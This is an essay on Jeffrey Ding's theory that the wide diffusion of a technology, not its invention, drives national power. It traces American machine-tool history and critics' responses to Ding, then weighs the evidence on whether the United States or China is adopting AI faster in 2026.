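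Richard Nelson and Gavin Wright, in *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership* (1992), attribute the American lead in mass production largely to natural resources and the size of the domestic market. Cheap iron, coal and copper lowered the cost of building and running machines. A large market made the machines worth setting up, since a machinist who spends a day preparing a turret lathe needs to make thousands of screws to justify the time.

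British experience supports the argument about markets. The British government bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield in the 1850s, so British engineers could see how they worked. But according to Rosenberg, the milling machine didn't become common in England until bicycles became popular in the 1890s. Britain still had far fewer engineering students than the United States, but its manufacturers adopted the machine once they had a product to make in large numbers.

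Natural resources are harder to separate from engineering. Chile had excellent copper, but its share of the world market fell from 40 percent to under 4 percent by 1911. American companies with newer methods then took over many of its mines. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney use this case to argue that a country needs engineers to benefit from its natural resources. Their example concerns mining engineers and copper, but the argument probably applies to iron and coal too.

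Another old argument is that American workers were scarce and expensive, so employers had more reason to replace them with machines. The American South fits this argument, because wages there were low and it had almost no machine tool industry, even though its firms could sell to the same national market as northern ones. But the South also had lower literacy and fewer engineers (60 per 100,000 male workers, compared with 160 in the North). Wright emphasized that the South had missed the early stages of the American system and so lacked firms that knew how to adapt machines. His account is close to Ding's, except that much of the missing knowledge was the kind people learned in machine shops.

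Federal armories started the American system by paying for work on interchangeable parts long before it was cheap, and their methods spread to private firms. This explains the United States' lead by the 1850s better than it explains the following sixty years.

Mass schooling is a weaker alternative explanation for the period before 1914. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have shown how important American high schools became, but most of their growth came later, when the share of young people in high school rose from 18 percent in 1910 to 71 percent in 1940. Ding also notes that in 1913 the average British adult of working age had spent more years in primary and secondary school than the average American. Basic literacy may have mattered a lot within the United States, but it can't easily explain an advantage over Britain.

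Several of these explanations can be true together. A large market gives a factory owner a reason to buy a milling machine, and a competent engineer makes the machine less likely to sit idle. Apprenticeship also fits Ding's general theory, since he counts training outside schools as skill infrastructure, and it competes only with his emphasis on colleges. Comparing Britain with the United States can't show how much each factor contributed, because the United States had a larger market, more expensive labor and more engineers at the same time.

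### The Asia Policy roundtable

In October 2025 the journal *Asia Policy* published *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply. The reviewers mostly accepted that earlier scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. None of them examined whether American colleges had sped up the spread of machine tools.

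Victor Seow, a Harvard historian of science and technology in East Asia, welcomed Ding's focus on how widely people use a technology rather than who invents it. Historians of technology had been arguing for that focus for some time, and Ding names one of them, David Edgerton, as an inspiration. But Seow thought Ding looked at technology too much from the point of view of the state. National figures don't show how people maintain, alter and use their machines, and someone has to decide what counts as successful adoption.

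This is a fair criticism of the machine tool evidence. Total horsepower doesn't show whether a factory kept its lathes accurate or whether its parts were really interchangeable. Seow also reads Ding as treating governments as the main agents of diffusion. If that is Ding's view, it fits the American case poorly, because private donors and engineering societies did so much.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, found the argument persuasive but "devoid of politics." He complained that Ding says little about the trade-offs of spreading a technology or about who wins and loses. The Morrill Act is a good example. Southern members of Congress had opposed federal aid for colleges, and many left when their states seceded, which made it easier to pass the law in 1862. A theory that starts with the colleges doesn't explain why the United States got them when it did.

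In his reply, Ding agreed that the politics deserve more study and suggested starting with who lobbies for diffusion. Its benefits are spread over many firms and workers, so no single group has much reason to lobby for it, whereas a leading industry can campaign for its own subsidies. He also suggested that decentralized education systems may respond faster when industry needs new skills. That could describe the American colleges, but he offered it as a question for research. He defended leaving the politics out by saying that scholars had to know which institutions mattered before they could explain why some countries built them.

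Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raised the objection that matters most for the German case. They wanted Ding to say in advance which arrangements of schools, teachers and employers would work, instead of inferring this from the results. Ding conceded that he does not specify this, because the form of such training has changed too much, from evening lectures for British mechanics to computer science degrees. Its purpose, he wrote, has always been to broaden and systematize engineering knowledge. But German colleges and technical schools had much the same purpose, so that purpose cannot explain how the American ones differed.

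## What does the American case imply for AI and US-China competition?

Ding expects artificial intelligence (AI) to spread through the economy much as machine tools did. Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay that he adapted from his book for *Foreign Affairs*, criticizes American and Chinese leaders for worrying too much about who invents the best AI. He argues as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, so its gains will come from many industries.
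2. Those gains will take decades, because firms have to change how they work before a new technology makes them much more productive.
3. No country can keep the basic inventions to itself for that long, so the country that adopts them most widely will benefit most.
4. Every firm that adopts AI needs someone who can fit it to the business, so a large supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more than a few elite laboratories.

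Ding offers some direct evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology. In a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said that patents citing machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology. His evidence for the long delay is historical, mainly from electricity. His claim about ordinary engineers depends most on the American case, so the doubts about shop training and Germany's engineers also apply to that claim.

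Ding wants the United States to give community colleges more support for training AI workers and to fully carry out the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law better known for subsidizing chip factories. For small and medium-sized firms, he recommends applied technology centers, which do testing and applied research for industry, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal program whose specialists help manufacturers use new methods. On the podcast he also recommended skilled immigration and internships that universities and companies pay for jointly. He still favors research spending but thinks Washington recommends it for everything. He objects to denying visas to Chinese graduate students and doubts that controls on advanced chips can cut China off from AI.

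*China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding 2023), testimony to a commission that advises Congress, restricts Ding's claim to long-term economic growth. A country that invents first may still gain military power, prestige or control over supply chains. On the podcast, Ding acknowledged that AI could break the historical pattern if AI systems start building better AI systems. People who expect this focus on what is happening inside AI laboratories, whereas he compares AI with older technologies, and he didn't think either approach was definitely right. He still expected diffusion to take decades, because people would have to monitor the systems and reorganize work around them.

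### How Ding compared the two countries

Ding used most of the following figures in his 2023 testimony. The cloud figures come from his 2024 essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*. Many firms get access to AI through cloud computing, which means renting computing power and software over the internet.

| Measure | Date of data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference | 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
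| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 report | 16th | 83rd |
| Average world rank on measures of innovation | 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world rank on measures of diffusion | 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |

The two average ranks come from the Global Innovation Index, which a United Nations agency publishes. Ding himself sorted the index's indicators into innovation and diffusion. China nearly matches the United States on the innovation indicators but falls well behind on the diffusion indicators. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit."

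The university count is Ding's most direct measure of who can train AI engineers. There is one such university for about every 2 million Americans and one for about every 49 million Chinese. But a conference paper is an odd test of ordinary engineering education. It measures research, which Ding says other analysts overrate, and it gives a university with one published researcher the same weight as Tsinghua, one of China's best. A similar test in 1880 might have excluded Worcester, whose students learned by making goods for sale. The number of graduates who can apply AI in a business would be a better measure, though much harder to collect.

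Cloud adoption is closer to what Ding wants to measure, but his figures were six years old when he used them in 2024. The information technology ranking was seven years old, though he described it in the present tense. He also cited a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country was short of 5 million AI workers. Such a shortage could mean China trains too few people, or that many Chinese firms want to use AI.

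In 2024 Ding had good reason to think that American businesses were starting from a stronger position, but none of the figures in the table measures how much firms were using AI.

### Which country uses AI more in 2026?

Estimates of AI use disagree about whether China or the United States uses it more. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones said they used generative AI, although slightly more of the American ones had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey in March 2025 found almost no difference, with 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. Microsoft bases its estimate partly on data from its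 own products, which probably capture less of the AI use in China.

Newer figures are inconclusive. *China Focus* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites an October KPMG report in which 81 percent of Chinese firms had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide. It also cites a survey in which 97.5 percent of professionals used AI at least weekly, but a recruitment website helped run that survey, so it probably reached more office workers than factory workers.

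The US Census Bureau found that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Firm size and question wording probably explain much of the difference, so comparing the Census figure with KPMG's does not show that China is four times ahead.

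Ding distrusts such surveys too. In a mid-2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he called them close to meaningless because firms interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would rather count job postings for AI engineers, or tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that AI models process. Token counts can also mislead, because a wasteful firm uses more tokens.

Firms can also use AI without benefiting from it. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reported in September that almost half of 205 executives surveyed in China were disappointed with their returns. Ding would expect a long delay between adoption and results. But the evidence on the four Western countries is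 already somewhat old. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the fieldwork ended in January 2026, before most of that year's new models came out.

### The study of 1,181 firms

The RAND Corporation's widely cited comparison of 1,181 Chinese and American companies, *AI Development in the United States and China* (August 17, 2026), does not measure AI adoption. Zhou (2026) described it under the headline *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, but RAND compiled a dataset of firms that develop AI and did not survey firms that use it.

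Only about a fifth of the developers in each country made foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Most of the rest built products for particular tasks or industries. American developers were more concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

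This suggests that China has many companies trying to sell AI to factories. It doesn't show how many factories have bought it, just as a list of toolmakers in 1900 wouldn't show how many workshops had a milling machine.

Good counts exist for factory robots. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. China had more than five times as many, or about a quarter more per person. In 2023, Ding named industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, so this part of his evidence now looks weak. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements without much AI, but factories that already have robots may find it easier to add AI to them.

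The United States keeps its advantage in cloud computing. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in cloud infrastructure and digital services, China as dominant in connected devices, and the two sides as equal in AI models. CSIS also describes China's cloud adoption as relatively low. The United States may therefore be better placed to spread AI through offices, and China through factories. Services make up most of the American economy, so an advantage in offices could be worth more there, but nobody has measured how AI's spread through offices and through factories would each affect productivity.

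### Do the two governments favor diffusion?

China's government already treats AI much as Ding recommends. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost everything. In an August 2025 plan for their main program, AI Plus, the State Council called for more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027.

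China's education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018, and universities across the country quickly adopted it. According to a Chinese white paper Ding cites, many of them lacked the computers and data to give students practical experience. Schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. Ding prefers the American system, in which each university can decide whether AI needs its own degree or belongs in computer science. The Morrill Act gave the states similar freedom, although it left employers in 1900 unsure what a graduate could do.

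President Trump signed an order in April 2025 that set up a task force on AI education and called for more teacher training and apprenticeships. The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July and described slow adoption as a bottleneck. Ding agreed, but in an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), he compared the administration's plan to treating an ankle sprain "while the patient is bleeding out." He said the administration had hurt the country's ability to spread AI much more than it had helped.

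### Has Ding changed his mind?

Ding has not changed his main conclusion. He told UBS that the United States had "a much larger margin to fail" and that he would be very surprised if China came out ahead. He still cited cloud computing, digital business records and connections between universities and companies as his reasons, but gave no newer figures. He added that Chinese firms are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions.

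Ding has become more worried about American policy. In 2024 he already thought Washington was too concerned with keeping inventions from China. By 2026 he was most concerned that it was restricting foreign students and reducing support for universities and community colleges. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), in which he proposes a national strategy for AI diffusion, compares the competition to a marathon. He therefore probably sees such cuts as more damaging than a few months' delay in releasing a model.

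Others think China is already ahead in putting AI to use. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may be years ahead in deployment because its government treats AI as infrastructure. In a paper reported by Chow (2026), Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors say China could end American dominance in AI within 10 to 20 years. They credit cheap open models, which companies can download and run themselves. These writers largely accept Ding's view that diffusion matters most, but disagree with him about which country is better at it.

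Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, has moved closer to Ding's conclusion for a different reason. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, he credits China with better coordinated efforts to integrate AI, but he now finds its weaknesses daunting, above all its shortage of computing power. The United States has about seven times as much as China, and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to competing.

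Wang's point weakens Ding's comparison with machine tools. A country could build its own lathes once its mechanics understood the design, but very few companies can make advanced chips, and firms need chips to run AI as well as to develop it. Export controls could therefore slow diffusion in China even if they don't stop its laboratories from making good models.

It is also getting harder to say which country's technology a firm is using. Daniel Greene's (2026) review of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* begins with President Biden celebrating a new chip factory in Arizona. The factory belongs to a Taiwanese company whose founder studied and worked in the United States. One of the company's largest customers is Apple, which has its phones assembled in countries such as China and Malaysia. Software crosses borders even more easily. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses a Chinese model for customer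 service. This supports Ding's claim that no country can monopolize AI, but it complicates his national rankings. In a working paper, Ding himself argues that foreign investment and mobile workers have blurred the line between domestic and foreign companies.

### Could AI replace the engineers needed to adopt it?

A factory that bought a milling machine had to hire someone who knew how to use it or wait for its own workers to learn. An AI model can explain its own use and write much of the software that connects it to a company's records. If it does this well enough, a small firm that buys the model also gets some of the engineering skill needed to use it.

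AI models already do some of the engineering work at AI companies. Infobae, a news site, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing the work. If other firms can do the same, having fewer AI engineers would hurt China less than Ding expects, and the price and quality of the models would matter more. That would revive part of the leading-sector argument, because the country with the best models would also have the best automated engineers. Open models would weaken this advantage because firms in other countries could use them too.

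But Anthropic is far from a typical firm. Its staff are experts in AI, its work is already digital, and programmers can test code by running it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Many business decisions, such as which jobs to combine or who should be responsible for a mistake, are open-ended.

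The history of electricity fits their argument, because owners were slow to rearrange their factories around electric motors. The executives in the four-country survey who regularly used AI may be at a similar stage, since executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. This is a good reason to expect diffusion to take longer than improvements in the models, but it doesn't show that firms are short of engineers. They may instead be short of managers who are willing and able to reorganize the work.

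When the podcast's host, Cardiff Garcia, asked whether adopting AI might require skills other than engineering, Ding agreed that creativity and communication could matter. But he defended his emphasis on engineering, saying that it turns good practice into standard methods that others can follow. Sellers's screw thread gave machinists such a standard. For AI, the equivalent could be standard ways of organizing data or of testing a model before a hospital relies on it. A country might need only a few specialists to write such standards and many more people to apply them.

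### Who is today's mechanical engineer?

In the UBS interview, Ding points to a developer who can take an open model, train it further on an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work. AI can now do much of the programming in that job, but the developer still needs to know the industry to judge whether the result is any good.

An insurance company that wants to use AI to process claims needs someone to choose which claims the AI should handle, test it on old claims with known outcomes, and decide when an employee must check its work. An experienced claims manager with some technical training might do this better than a new computer science graduate. The nearest equivalent in 1900 was the machinist who set up a turret lathe so that less skilled workers could use it, and he usually learned in a shop. Neither Ding's count of universities nor the adoption surveys show whether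 the United States or China has more people like this.

This affects what a new Morrill Act for AI should pay for. Ding's proposals to help small firms are closer to the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 than to the Morrill Act. The Smith-Lever Act paid land-grant colleges to send advisers to farmers. Another approach is to expand college teaching. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Jerry Moran introduced the NSF AI Education Act, which proposed scholarships and centers of AI excellence at community colleges.

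A new law would need to avoid defining its subject too narrowly. Ding said on the podcast that a training program designed a few years earlier might have focused on image recognition and missed language models. The Morrill Act referred broadly to the mechanic arts, so colleges could add electrical engineering when students wanted it.

Speed is a harder problem, because American engineering graduates became numerous only in the 1890s, about thirty years after the Morrill Act. If AI spreads faster than machine tools did, new degree programs could come too late to make much difference, and short courses for current workers would be a better use of the money.
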